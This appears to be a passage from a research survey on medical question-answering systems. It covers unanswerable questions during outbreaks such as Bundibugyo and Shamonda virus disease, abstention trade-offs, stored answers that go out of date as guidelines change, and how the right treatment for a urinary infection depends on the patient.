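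Over all three runs, the experts asked 256 different questions and marked 56% as ready. They judged that the other 44% never had enough evidence. Krithara and colleagues also report that "30% of them were answered successfully", which could mean 30% of all the questions or of the ready ones. Either way, at least 70% of the questions ended without a successful answer. That share is high, but the experts were asked for questions that might not have answers yet, so it may not hold for questions from the public.

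The experts seemed very satisfied with the paragraph-length answers that the systems wrote once a question was ready. This is good evidence that waiting for enough material before answering can work. But the experts always decided when there was enough, so the results do not show that a system can make that decision. Each expert also graded the answers to their own questions, and Krithara and colleagues do not present the results as an objective measure of performance.

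EPIC-QA, a test that the U.S. National Library of Medicine helped to create, separated experts' questions from the public's. The first set had 45 questions from experts and 42 from the public, and the second had 30 from each (Goodwin, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2022, *Automatic question answering for multiple stakeholders, the epidemic question answering dataset*). The two groups often asked about the same thing but needed different replies. An expert who asks how a vaccine works wants the exact biological mechanism, while most other people want a general description.

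The supply of documents was also very uneven. The first set came with 129,069 research articles from June 2020 and only 925 pages from government and health agency websites. By October the research collection had grown to 236,035 articles. Information that a specialist could find in a journal might not yet have appeared on any page written for patients.

Goodwin and colleagues counted any statement that answered a question as an answer, whether or not it was accurate. This was sensible because they wanted to map every claim in the documents, including errors that people might come across on their own. But a high score on EPIC-QA shows only that a system found claims, so it can't be used to tell how many of the 147 questions had a reliable answer at the time.

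Other projects matched the public's questions to official pages of frequently asked questions (FAQs). COVID-Q, which Wei and colleagues assembled in 2020, contains 1,690 questions in 207 groups of similar questions. Many questions that appeared in several sources had no answer on any FAQ page from bodies such as the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These questions are the simplest case of the missing-answer problem, although researchers may have had answers that the official pages lacked. The number of official pages grew quickly. COUGH, a test of FAQ retrieval for COVID-19, drew on about 16,000 entries from 55 websites.

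covidAsk, a system from Korea University, took another route and searched the research literature for short answers in real time. Its developers built their test questions from information that bodies such as the CDC and WHO had published. A test made this way favours questions that somebody has already answered, so it says little about how a system behaves when nobody has.

### Bundibugyo virus disease

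Scientists first identified Bundibugyo virus during an outbreak in Uganda in 2007–2008. By 2026 it had caused few outbreaks, and there was still little evidence on how to prevent or treat it. PolitiFact (2026) reports that early samples from a cluster of severe illness among Congolese health workers tested negative for Ebola virus, so the disease was unidentified for a short time until further tests found Bundibugyo.

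The outbreak became very large. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths as of 2 December. All of the licensed vaccines and drugs that a pool of Ebola answers would mention were made for Ebola virus:

| Product | Licensed for | Position on Bundibugyo virus |
|---|---|---|
| Ervebo (vaccine) | Ebola virus | In a trial since October 2026; protection in people unknown |
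| Zabdeno and Mvabea (two-part vaccine) | Ebola virus | Not approved |
| Ansuvimab, sold as Ebanga (antibody) | Ebola virus | Not approved |
| Inmazeb (mixture of three antibodies) | Ebola virus | Not approved; WHO's advisers considered it for research |

WHO's Q&A page *Ebola vaccines* (2026), dated 9 November, mentions only Ervebo as licensed, prequalified by WHO and available, whereas WHO's fact sheet reports two approved vaccines. The number a system gave would depend on which page it retrieved, but neither page lists a vaccine for Bundibugyo.

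Ervebo is the hardest case for a retrieval system because the stored answer might be partly right. Animal studies and blood samples from vaccinated people suggest that Ervebo could give some protection against Bundibugyo virus, but WHO considers this evidence insufficient to tell whether the vaccine protects people, or how well. WHO (2026) therefore recommended on 31 August that countries use Ervebo against Bundibugyo only within research protocols. The Tumaini trial, which began in October, offers vaccination to people who may have been exposed through a known patient.

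WHO recommends Ervebo for health workers in places at risk of future outbreaks of Ebola virus disease. Those places overlap with the Bundibugyo outbreak area, so a nurse there may well receive the vaccine. WHO asks vaccinators to explain that it has been proven only against Ebola virus disease, and to advise people to keep taking every precaution against Bundibugyo. If the nurse asks a system "Does Ervebo protect me against Ebola?" and gets a stored "yes", that answer is correct for Ebola virus disease but could lead the nurse to take less care around patients with Bundibugyo.

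The drugs present a similar problem. *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*, an update from IPPS, a secretariat that tracks vaccine and treatment development in epidemics, reports that regulators had approved Inmazeb and Ebanga only for the Zaire species. Sixty days later, there was still no approved drug for Bundibugyo, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026), but the PARTNERS trial had enrolled its first patient on 2 July. It aimed to recruit 700 to 1,000 people and compare supportive care alone with the antibody treatment MBP134, the antiviral remdesivir, and the two together.

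Part of the answer did exist. WHO's guideline on filoviruses, the family that includes the Ebola viruses, covers Bundibugyo too. It makes recommendations on giving fluids, treating shock and suspected bacterial infection, and following up survivors. WHO's fact sheet adds that early supportive care improves survival. A system with these documents in its pool could give sound advice on care, even though nobody could yet recommend a specific drug.

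Published tests of question-answering systems on this outbreak are hard to find and may not exist. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026) tested an AI system on it, but the task was to predict where the disease would spread in three Congolese provinces. Broader tests of chatbots are no substitute. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes one from February 2025, before the outbreak, in which researchers asked five popular chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The models tested are now old.

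### Shamonda virus

In October 2026 French authorities announced the first documented human infection with Shamonda virus, which midges spread among livestock. The patient, an older man with a severely weakened immune system, developed a serious brain illness in September and died on 8 October. Contagion Live's *FAQ* (2026) adds that he had received a stem cell transplant. Researchers had known of the virus since 1965, but only in animals, so no answer pool could have contained evidence about the disease in people.

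WHO published its own questions and answers, which EconoTimes' *WHO Says Evidence on Shamonda in People Remains Limited After France Case* (2026) quotes. WHO explains there that information about the human disease is limited because only one person is known to have had it. No treatment or vaccine is available. WHO's *Shamonda virus in human* (2026), its outbreak notice, identifies further gaps:

- The source of the patient's infection is unknown.
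- The route of infection is unknown, though an insect bite is the likeliest explanation and investigators are also looking at food.
- WHO cannot yet reliably assess the risk to public health.

A system with no page on Shamonda virus could return several plausible but wrong answers. It might describe symptoms in cattle, such as fever, diarrhoea and a fall in milk production. It might also return an answer about Schmallenberg virus, a close relative, and reassure someone that the infection doesn't occur in people.

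An ordinary web search can return answers about the wrong disease. In late 2026, a search of one web index for WHO's Shamonda questions and answers returned 20 results, none of them about Shamonda. The first was *Questions and answers about Ebola virus disease*, from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). That page describes a disease that usually passes from person to person and kills about 65% of those infected. French investigators have found no sign that Shamonda passes between people, and a single case cannot establish a death rate. This was only one search, but it could have led a worried reader to believe, without evidence, that Shamonda spreads between people and kills most of those it infects.

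The early reports on Shamonda also differ. The title of Bonnet, Labussière-Wallet and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Fatal encephalitis caused by Shamonda virus Europe 1 (SHAV-EU1)*, attributes the patient's brain inflammation to the virus. The French health ministry calls the link very likely. According to EconoTimes, ECDC says investigators have not established whether the virus caused the death or contributed to it. The reports differ partly because they address different questions, since a virus can cause brain inflammation in a patient who then dies of something else. A system that returned only one of these reports would make the matter seem either more settled or more doubtful than it was.

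The same is true of the risk to everyone else. Euronews' *Shamonda virus* (2026) reports ECDC's view that the case poses no wider threat to Europeans, while WHO considers it too early to assess the risk reliably. A good reply would give both views and their dates. It could also explain that the views differ less than they seem to, because an agency can find no sign of a wider threat after one case and still know very little.

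### Abstention

When the pool has no answer that applies, the main alternative to returning the nearest match is abstention, meaning that the system declines to answer or replies that the answer isn't known. Whether it should do so depends on how likely the best match is to apply and on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the answer applies, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one, and count abstention as zero. The system should answer only if

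p × b > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h / (b + h)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is right is above 90%. If refusing also does harm, because a sick person waits at home, the required probability is lower.

A designer has to estimate *p* from past questions where people have checked whether the top answer applied, because a retrieval score is not a probability. An emerging condition has no such questions yet. An estimate based on years of questions about familiar diseases will tend to be too optimistic in the first weeks of an outbreak.

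Systems have long had trouble recognising that a text lacks the answer. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that people had written to look answerable. Each came with a paragraph that contained a plausible but wrong answer, much like the Ebola answer to the Bundibugyo question. A strong system of the time scored 86% on the earlier version of the test, where every question had an answer, and 66% on the new one.

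Better models have not eliminated the problem. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions, some of which had no known answer. Larger models were little better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Those models are more than a year old, and the questions came from many fields besides medicine, so current medical systems may do better.

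Refusing too often is also a problem. Suppose a system correctly refuses 80% of the questions that have no stored answer and wrongly refuses 10% of those that do. In a normal month, 50 of every 1,000 questions might have no stored answer. The system would then make 40 correct refusals and 95 mistaken ones, so about 70% of its refusals would be wrong and users may learn to ignore them. If an outbreak raised the number of unanswerable questions to 500 in 1,000, the system would make 400 correct refusals and 50 mistaken ones, so only 11% would be wrong. The same cut-off for refusing could therefore be too strict in a normal month and about right during an outbreak.

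A system that refuses a whole question can also withhold the most important part of the answer. Replying only "not known" to "Is there a drug for Bundibugyo virus disease?" would leave out the advice on early care. In August 2026, a good system would have replied that no drug was approved for this virus, that the approved Ebola drugs were for a different virus, and that trials were under way. It would also have told anyone with symptoms to seek care at once, because early fluids and treatment of symptoms improve the chance of survival.

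## Stored answers that go out of date

A stored answer can be right for years and then become wrong. In the notation used earlier, c(q, p, t) changes with the date *t*, while the entry in the pool stays the same. Sometimes the change is sudden and widely reported, as with corticosteroids for COVID-19. More often, a medical society revises a few recommendations in a long guideline, and whoever runs the answer pool doesn't hear about it.

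### How long medical evidence lasts

Guidelines rest largely on systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on a question. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 on drugs, devices and procedures. They looked for signs that a review needed updating, such as new information about harm or a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect. The median time before such a sign appeared was 5.5 years. However, 23% of the reviews showed one within two years, including 7% that showed one on the day of publication.

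Those 7% were possible because a review starts to age when the search for studies ends, which can be long before publication. Only 11% of the reviews showed a sign within two years of the search ending. A pool that dates its entries by publication therefore makes them look more current than they are.

Individual recommendations seem to last about as long. In *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, 25 of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines, on depression, childhood obesity, prostate cancer and stroke, potentially needed an update after four to five years. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites a somewhat faster rate, with about 20% out of date within three years. At either rate, most answers in a five-year-old pool are still right, which makes the wrong ones hard to notice.

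A review that needs updating may still have the right conclusion. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes many of the best-known reviews and updates some of them. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined Cochrane reviews from 2010 and found a changed conclusion in only 8 of 204 updates that pooled results for a main outcome. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that 64.3% of 8,477 reviews had never been updated. They point out that some of these may still be current because no important study has appeared since. An old review's date doesn't show whether it is still current.

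Guidance on a new disease goes out of date much faster than most guidance. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, kept its COVID-19 guidelines under continuous review from March 2020. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, tracked 1,182 of the recommendations. The median lifespan was 739 days, compared with about five years for ordinary NICE guidelines, and recommendations about drugs lasted only 335 days. Part of the difference arises because NICE staff searched for new evidence every week, and the count includes editorial changes and withdrawals. Still, a system that gave all its stored answers the same expiry date would keep those about COVID-19 drugs far too long and discard those about anatomy sooner than necessary.

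### Why the old answer can rank first

A 2021 Spanish guideline on rectal cancer did not formally recommend going without surgery for patients whose tumour had disappeared after initial treatment. It reserved the alternative, a programme of close monitoring called watch-and-wait, for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version advises doctors to present watch-and-wait as an option for patients with a well-documented complete response, because cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives this pair as an example of a genuine reversal.

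A pool that contains both the older and newer versions has two conflicting answers to "Can I avoid surgery?" Neither BM25 nor a dense retriever's dot product includes a date, so other properties of the texts determine which answer ranks first.

One of these is the number of copies. Suppose ten passages match the question about equally well, nine based on the 2021 guideline and one on the 2025 version. If small differences in wording decide the order at random, the new passage ranks first one time in ten. In general, with *m* old passages and one new one, the chance that the new one is among the top *k* is

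k / (m + 1)

By this calculation, the top five passages have a 50% chance of including the new advice. Even when they do, a language model that reads them gets four passages with the old advice and one with the new.

Old guidance has had longer to spread into textbooks, leaflets and web pages. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) counted how often the title of each Cochrane review appeared in the training text of OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. The average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Much training text comes from the same public web that search systems index, although it isn't itself an answer pool.

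The wording of questions can also favour old answers, because people tend to ask in terms they already know. Someone who has heard that surgery always follows treatment will ask about surgery, whereas the new advice is mostly about watch-and-wait. The system is then less likely to retrieve the new text, especially if it searches by matching words.

Adding "2025" to the question is an unreliable way to get current answers. Word matching ranks passages higher if they contain "2025", including those from an old page with a new copyright line, but it does not raise the ranking of passages from a current guideline that prints its date only on the cover.

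### Old guidance in language models

Language models can repeat old guidance even when they retrieve nothing, because they learned from text written at many dates. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes tested this with 512 questions to which successive Cochrane reviews had given different verdicts ("supported", "refuted" or "not enough information"). For example, a 2011 review called for better studies of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 the reviewers had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and bacterial resistance increases.

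The 512 questions are a third of the 1,535 that had more than one review, a far higher rate than 8 in 204. The researchers probably found more changes because they compared versions over periods of up to two decades and counted any change among the three verdicts. The most common change was from "not enough information" to one of the other two.

Eight models answered from memory: GPT-4o, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and two biomedical models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral. The results are mixed, although Vladika and colleagues conclude that the models do better on older knowledge. Six models' answers matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, by at most 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, while those of Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new ones better. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers. Random guessing among three verdicts would give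 it about 33% of the time.

Their larger collection of 16,501 questions provides better evidence. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Most of the recent questions date from before the models' training ended, so the training cut-off alone can't explain the decline. Recent questions may be harder for other reasons.

TempoMed-Bench, the test that Guan and colleagues built, shows more clearly that models choose old guidance over other wrong answers. It has 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a difference between two versions of a guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I do not know". Each question names the organisation and the year. In one example, a Korean woman has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. She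 is not obese under the 2022 Korean guideline, because her BMI is below 25, but she has clinical obesity under the 2024 version.

The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and smaller open models, without giving them access to any documents. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 70.7% of cases, the superseded one in 15.1%, and one of the two invented alternatives in 2.9%. So most of the wrong recommendations it chose had once been correct. These errors are harder to catch than random ones because a search will turn up official documents that support them.

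Naming the year in the question helped less than it should have. When the researchers asked for the older guideline's recommendation, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the current one. The researchers also asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with each statement as of every year from 2000 to 2026. The model switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases.

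Guan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 agentic search tools, which let a model decide what to look up. One tool set, ToolUniverse, raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points, from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another, Biomni, lowered it by 3.15 points. The starting figure is higher than the 70.7% from the main test, so only the changes are informative. ToolUniverse helped more with superseded guidance, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 51.9%.

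One failure the researchers examined involved a question about the follow-up that a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The system found the right guideline but also collected web results that included guidelines from 2016, 2017 and 2023, and it answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attributed the error mainly to conflicts between the pages. Another possible explanation is that the model never received the full recommendation. The search record they published consists largely of abstracts and short extracts, with very little about follow-up.

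### Recognising a revision and incorporating it

A system can find the right version and still give an incomplete answer. Suppose a model receives both the 2021 and 2025 advice on rectal cancer and replies that watch-and-wait is now an option. This reply *recognises* the revision, because it gets the direction of the change right, but doesn't fully *incorporate* it, because it leaves out the condition that the tumour must have disappeared completely and that doctors must have documented this well. A patient whose tumour had only shrunk might read it and turn down an operation they still need.

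Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, measured both abilities with a test called ChronoEvo. It contains 1,709 revisions from successive versions of clinical guidelines. For each one, the model received the old recommendation, supporting text from the new guideline and the year of each, and the task was to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then graded the answers. Four of the 14 models show the range:

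| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model tested. The others were two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 and models from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi, Gemma and Llama families. Newer models have come out since and may do better. Larger models within a family usually incorporated more revisions, but the gap between recognising a revision and incorporating it hardly narrowed.

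An incomplete answer can still be safe. Two surgeons assessed 300 of the responses without seeing GPT-5's grades and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision. They judged 61 of those clinically wrong and the other 83 acceptable. The surgeons graded incorporation slightly more strictly than GPT-5 did, which suggests that automatic grading did not create the gap. Their sample overrepresented some revision types, so their percentages don't apply to the whole test.

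Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often, it omitted a detail, gave the wrong strength of recommendation or applied the advice to the wrong group of patients. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully, probably because they contain more conditions. Outdated content remained most often when the revision changed the strength of a recommendation or widened the group it covered (about 11% of each), and least often when the recommendation was entirely new (3%).

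### Answer keys that have expired

The recorded answers in a test also go out of date, and systems then lose marks for giving current advice. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare questions from MedGUIDE, a 2025 test of decisions about cancer treatment, with the latest guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. The experts found that 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still agreed with the guidelines, but only 43.8% of those on the most common type of lung cancer did. NCCN revises its lung cancer guideline four to six times a year and its liver cancer guideline one to three times.

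Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions written from current guidance. With the best version of this training, the model's score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on the liver cancer questions and fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung cancer questions. The lung cancer result alone would suggest that the training was harmful.

The lung cancer results for larger models are just as misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%, but only 43.8% of the questions have recorded answers that still agree with current guidance, so the model must have matched outdated answers on at least 41% of the questions. This doesn't prove that it chose old guidance over new, because the current answer may not have been among the choices. But a model's high score on these questions is no evidence that its answers are up to date.

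Acting on outdated cancer guidance can delay treatment. For invasive thyroid cancer that surgeons cannot remove, whole-body imaging with radioactive iodine used to be routine, but NCCN now puts immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first. Question-answering benchmarks with old answers remain common. MedQuAD's answers date from 2019 or earlier, and researchers were still using them as reference answers in 2026. Recording the guideline version beside each benchmark answer would at least let researchers remove the outdated ones.

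### Dating and retiring stored answers

A designer can give every stored answer a start date, and an end date once something replaces it. The system then ranks only the answers that were valid on the date in question:

answer(q, t) = the *a* in *A* with start(a) ≤ t < end(a) and the highest s(q, a)

If the operator has retired every copy of the old advice, the system leaves it out of the ranking, even though its wording is closer to the question. Archiving retired answers is better than deleting them, because a clinician can then set *t* to 2022 to check whether a decision made that year followed the guidance of the time.

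It is hard to find the date when a guideline was replaced. Zeng and colleagues started with 3,411 chains of related guidelines that Guan and colleagues had assembled, and had to establish which guidelines had replaced which. A later date and a similar title were not enough, since the later document might be a summary or a separate guideline on a related topic. They ended up with 1,266 replacement links they trusted.

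A new version also keeps much of the old one. Zeng and colleagues had the full text of both versions for 379 links, and in 71 of these they could not verify any substantive change. Retiring every answer from an old version would discard good answers, so the dates need to apply to individual recommendations. This is feasible for a pool of guideline extracts but much harder for a dataset like Huatuo-26M, where a doctor's reply to a patient may not mention which guideline it follows.

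A cheaper method is to lower the score of old answers gradually, for example by multiplying it by

0.5^(age / h)

where *h* is the age at which an answer loses half its score. With *h* set to the 5.5 years that Shojania and colleagues found, a sound twenty-year-old explanation of what the pancreas does keeps 8% of its score. A two-year-old drug recommendation that a health authority withdrew last month keeps 78%. Recency is a reasonable way to choose between otherwise similar answers about treatment, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what somebody has withdrawn.

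### Living guidelines

Dates help only if someone revises the guidance when the evidence changes. In a *living* guideline, the authors keep searching for new evidence and revise single recommendations when needed, instead of waiting several years to rewrite the whole document. This suits a retrieval system because the publisher decides what has changed. NICE published its COVID-19 updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them. It had a rolling panel of experts available at short notice, and it reused data from other organisations.

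Other groups have found this pace hard to keep up. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 reviews that Cochrane had published as living ones. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated and only four had been updated more than once. When the researchers compared 16 of the reviews with a list of known trials, they found that the reviews covered 118 trials and omitted another 119 that seemed eligible. Review authors blamed editorial delays, the end of funding, the burden of screening search results and a return to their normal jobs as the pandemic wore on.

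Most of the authors interviewed still believed their conclusions were current and were frustrated that they had no way to tell readers so. A stored answer therefore needs two dates, one for when its content last changed and one for when someone last checked it. An answer from 2021 that an expert checked last month deserves more trust than one from 2024 that nobody has checked since. A system can show both dates with its reply with almost no extra work.

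### Prompts that stress the revision

When a language model writes the reply, the designer can instruct it to prefer the newer evidence. Zeng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on all 1,709 revisions. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. The share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the newer evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

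These gains are useful for one extra instruction, but they are small because the instruction targets leftover old advice, while most of this model's failures were missing or wrong details of the new advice. The researchers did not test the instruction on GPT-5.6 Sol or any other model. It also requires the system to have the new guidance and information about which text is newer, both of which ChronoEvo supplied.

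### Whether frequent re-indexing is enough

For some sources, outdated answers are only a maintenance problem, which rebuilding the index every night can solve. If a publisher overwrites each recommendation at a fixed web address and the system uses only that publisher, rebuilding the index replaces the old answer with the new one. This is partly why a small pool of official pages is safer than the open web.

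Re-indexing the open web adds new pages but keeps the old ones. If nine pages give the 2021 advice on rectal cancer, a nightly rebuild indexes all nine again.

Re-indexing can't add guidance that nobody has written yet. A system that rebuilds its index once a month picks up a new page after about 15 days on average, and a nightly rebuild cuts this to half a day. But Cochrane's living reviews took a median of 152 days from the search for studies to publication, so nightly rebuilding would shorten their total delay only from about 167 days to about 153. The proportional reduction would be larger for NICE's COVID-19 recommendations, where the publisher needed 29 days and the total delay would fall from about 44 days to 30.

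A system can retrieve the current page and still give an incomplete answer. Suppose it retrieved the current version nine times out of ten and then used it as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did in ChronoEvo (77.9%). If the two kinds of failure are independent, it would give a complete and current recommendation about 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.779). Perfect retrieval would raise this to about 78%, and re-indexing more often could not raise it further.

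## Answers that depend on age, sex, symptoms, complications and stage

An up-to-date recommendation can still be wrong for the person who reads it. For example, the right answer to "How should a urinary tract infection be treated?" depends mostly on the patient, because these infections are common and doctors know them well.

### One infection, six patients

NICE publishes one guideline for infections of the bladder and another for infections of the kidney. Together they give these first-choice treatments:

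| Patient | Treatment | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman of 25 | Nitrofurantoin, or trimethoprim if resistance is unlikely | 3 days |
| Man of 40 | Trimethoprim or nitrofurantoin | 7 days |
| Pregnant woman | Nitrofurantoin, but not close to the birth | 7 days |
| Child of 8 | Trimethoprim if resistance is unlikely, or nitrofurantoin, in smaller doses | 3 days |
| Woman with poor kidney function | Trimethoprim if resistance is unlikely, otherwise usually pivmecillinam | 3 days |
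| Woman with fever and flank pain | Cefalexin | 7 to 10 days |

All of these drugs are antibiotics. The first five patients have an infection of the bladder only.

The healthy young woman may not need to start antibiotics immediately. NICE lets doctors give her a back-up prescription to use if her symptoms get worse or don't start to improve within 48 hours. The evidence for waiting comes only from non-pregnant women who did not seem to need immediate treatment. NICE advises immediate antibiotics for men, pregnant women and children.

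**Sex.** A man takes the same drugs for more than twice as long because his infection may involve the prostate, which many antibiotics reach poorly. Nitrofurantoin is the wrong choice if a doctor suspects prostate involvement. According to a 2025 European guideline cited in *The case for more prudent prescribing of fluoroquinolones in primary care*, men seldom have a bladder infection that doesn't involve the prostate. Sex can also change the dose. In 2013 the US drug regulator halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, who clear it from the blood more slowly.

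Pregnancy can change which drugs a patient should take and whether she needs treatment at all. Nitrofurantoin can destroy a newborn's red blood cells, so NICE advises against it near the end of pregnancy. Trimethoprim, which interferes with the folate an embryo needs in the first weeks, is not among NICE's options for pregnant women. ACE inhibitors are a standard treatment for high blood pressure but can damage a fetus's kidneys. Doctors normally don't treat bacteria in the urine that cause no symptoms, but they do in pregnant women, because the bacteria can lead to a kidney infection and premature birth.

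**Age.** A child's dose depends on age or weight, and a baby under three months needs a specialist and intravenous antibiotics because young babies can deteriorate quickly. Age can also change the advice for adults. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people aged 60 and over not to start aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, because the risk of bleeding rises with age. For people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk of cardiovascular disease, it left the decision to the patient and doctor.

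A patient's other illnesses can also affect which drug is suitable. Nitrofurantoin works because healthy kidneys concentrate it in the urine. When they filter poorly, less of the drug reaches the bladder and more stays in the blood, where it can cause side effects. NICE sets the minimum estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of kidney function calculated from a blood test) at 45 ml per minute. Between 30 and 44, doctors may still use it with caution against bacteria that resist several other drugs. An eGFR below 30 also rules out metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes.

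**Symptoms.** Fever and flank pain suggest that the infection has reached a kidney, and too little nitrofurantoin gets into kidney tissue to treat it. NICE recommends cefalexin instead. Abnormal vaginal discharge can point to a different diagnosis, since 80% of patients with it do not have a urinary infection, according to NHS England's *Supply of nitrofurantoin capsules/tablets for the treatment of Urinary Tract Infection (UTI)* (2023), which sets out when pharmacists may treat these infections. Similarly, most people with back pain need no scan, but someone who has also lost bladder control needs one urgently.

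**Complications.** A urinary infection that might otherwise be treated with tablets becomes an emergency if it leads to sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The Hospitalist's *What's New in the 2025 IDSA Updates for Complicated UTIs* describes an 80-year-old man with fever, flank pain and signs of sepsis. Four months earlier, his urine had contained bacteria that break down many common antibiotics. Under the 2025 guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA), he receives ertapenem, a powerful intravenous antibiotic. Cefalexin, a common oral antibiotic, would probably fail. Treatment for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, also depends on complications. Many mild cases settle without antibiotics, but a perforated bowel may need surgery.

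The right answer can change with the stage of an illness. A woman whose symptoms have not improved after 48 hours on her first antibiotic is offered one from NICE's list of second choices. The 80-year-old man improved quickly, and by his third day in hospital the laboratory had identified a tablet that would work, so his doctors could stop the drip. Antivirals may be useful for only a short period. Doctors try to start them within about 48 hours of the first symptoms of influenza, or 72 hours of a shingles rash, because the drugs stop the virus from multiplying and do little once it has largely finished doing so.

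### Counting the cases

Suppose a system records five facts about each patient:

- age (3 months to 15 years, 16 to 64, or 65 and over)
- sex
- extent of the infection (bladder, kidney or suspected sepsis)
- eGFR (45 or more, 30 to 44, or below 30)
- serious penicillin allergy (yes or no)

That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 kinds of patient who could all ask the same question. Including pregnancy would add 18 more among women aged 16 to 64.

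But there are far fewer than 108 answers. The next table shows the number of different combinations of first-choice drug and treatment length under NICE's guidance, excluding pregnancy and assuming a low risk of resistance.

| Extent of infection | Kinds of patient | Different answers | Facts that still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 36 | 4 | Whether the patient is an adult man; whether eGFR is at least 45 |
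| Kidney | 36 | 3 | Serious penicillin allergy; for patients who have one, whether they are a child |
| Suspected sepsis | 36 | 1 | None, since everyone should go to hospital |

Many of the cases share an answer because a fact matters only in certain circumstances. Penicillin allergy doesn't affect the first choice for a bladder infection, since neither drug is a penicillin. It matters for a kidney infection because doctors usually avoid cefalexin, a related drug, in people with a serious penicillin allergy. Kidney function determines whether a patient can take nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection, but the drug shouldn't be used for a kidney infection at all.

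One web page could hold eight answers, and more if the reply has to include a dose, because NICE lists four age bands for trimethoprim in children alone. The answer can also depend on resistance. A woman who has taken trimethoprim in the past three months is more likely to have bacteria that resist it, so she may need a different drug from another woman of the same age with the same symptoms.

NHS England allows pharmacists to supply a single fixed treatment, three days of nitrofurantoin, to women aged 16 to 64 who have a bladder infection and are not pregnant, provided that none of about three dozen exclusions applies. These include recent fever, diabetes, living in a care home and an inherited enzyme deficiency that makes the drug dangerous to red blood cells.

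Whatever the patient's details, the instructions lead to one of six outcomes: the pharmacist supplies the drug, gives advice without an antibiotic, or refers the patient with one of four degrees of urgency. This makes a fixed answer reasonably safe, but a referral only passes the decision to someone else. For example, a woman with diabetes has to see a prescriber, who may well give her the same three days of nitrofurantoin.

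A system that reads only the question has no such checks. "Three days of nitrofurantoin" would probably suit most people who ask, so the accuracy ceiling described earlier might be fairly high. That answer would still be wrong for people such as the woman with a kidney infection.

### What an average can hide

Choosing the right branch of a guideline does not guarantee that the treatment will work for a particular patient. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 720 Spanish women with symptoms of a simple urinary infection. Among those who took nitrofurantoin, a recommended drug, 74% had no symptoms after seven days. The other quarter still had symptoms, and the overall rate does not help a doctor identify such patients in advance.

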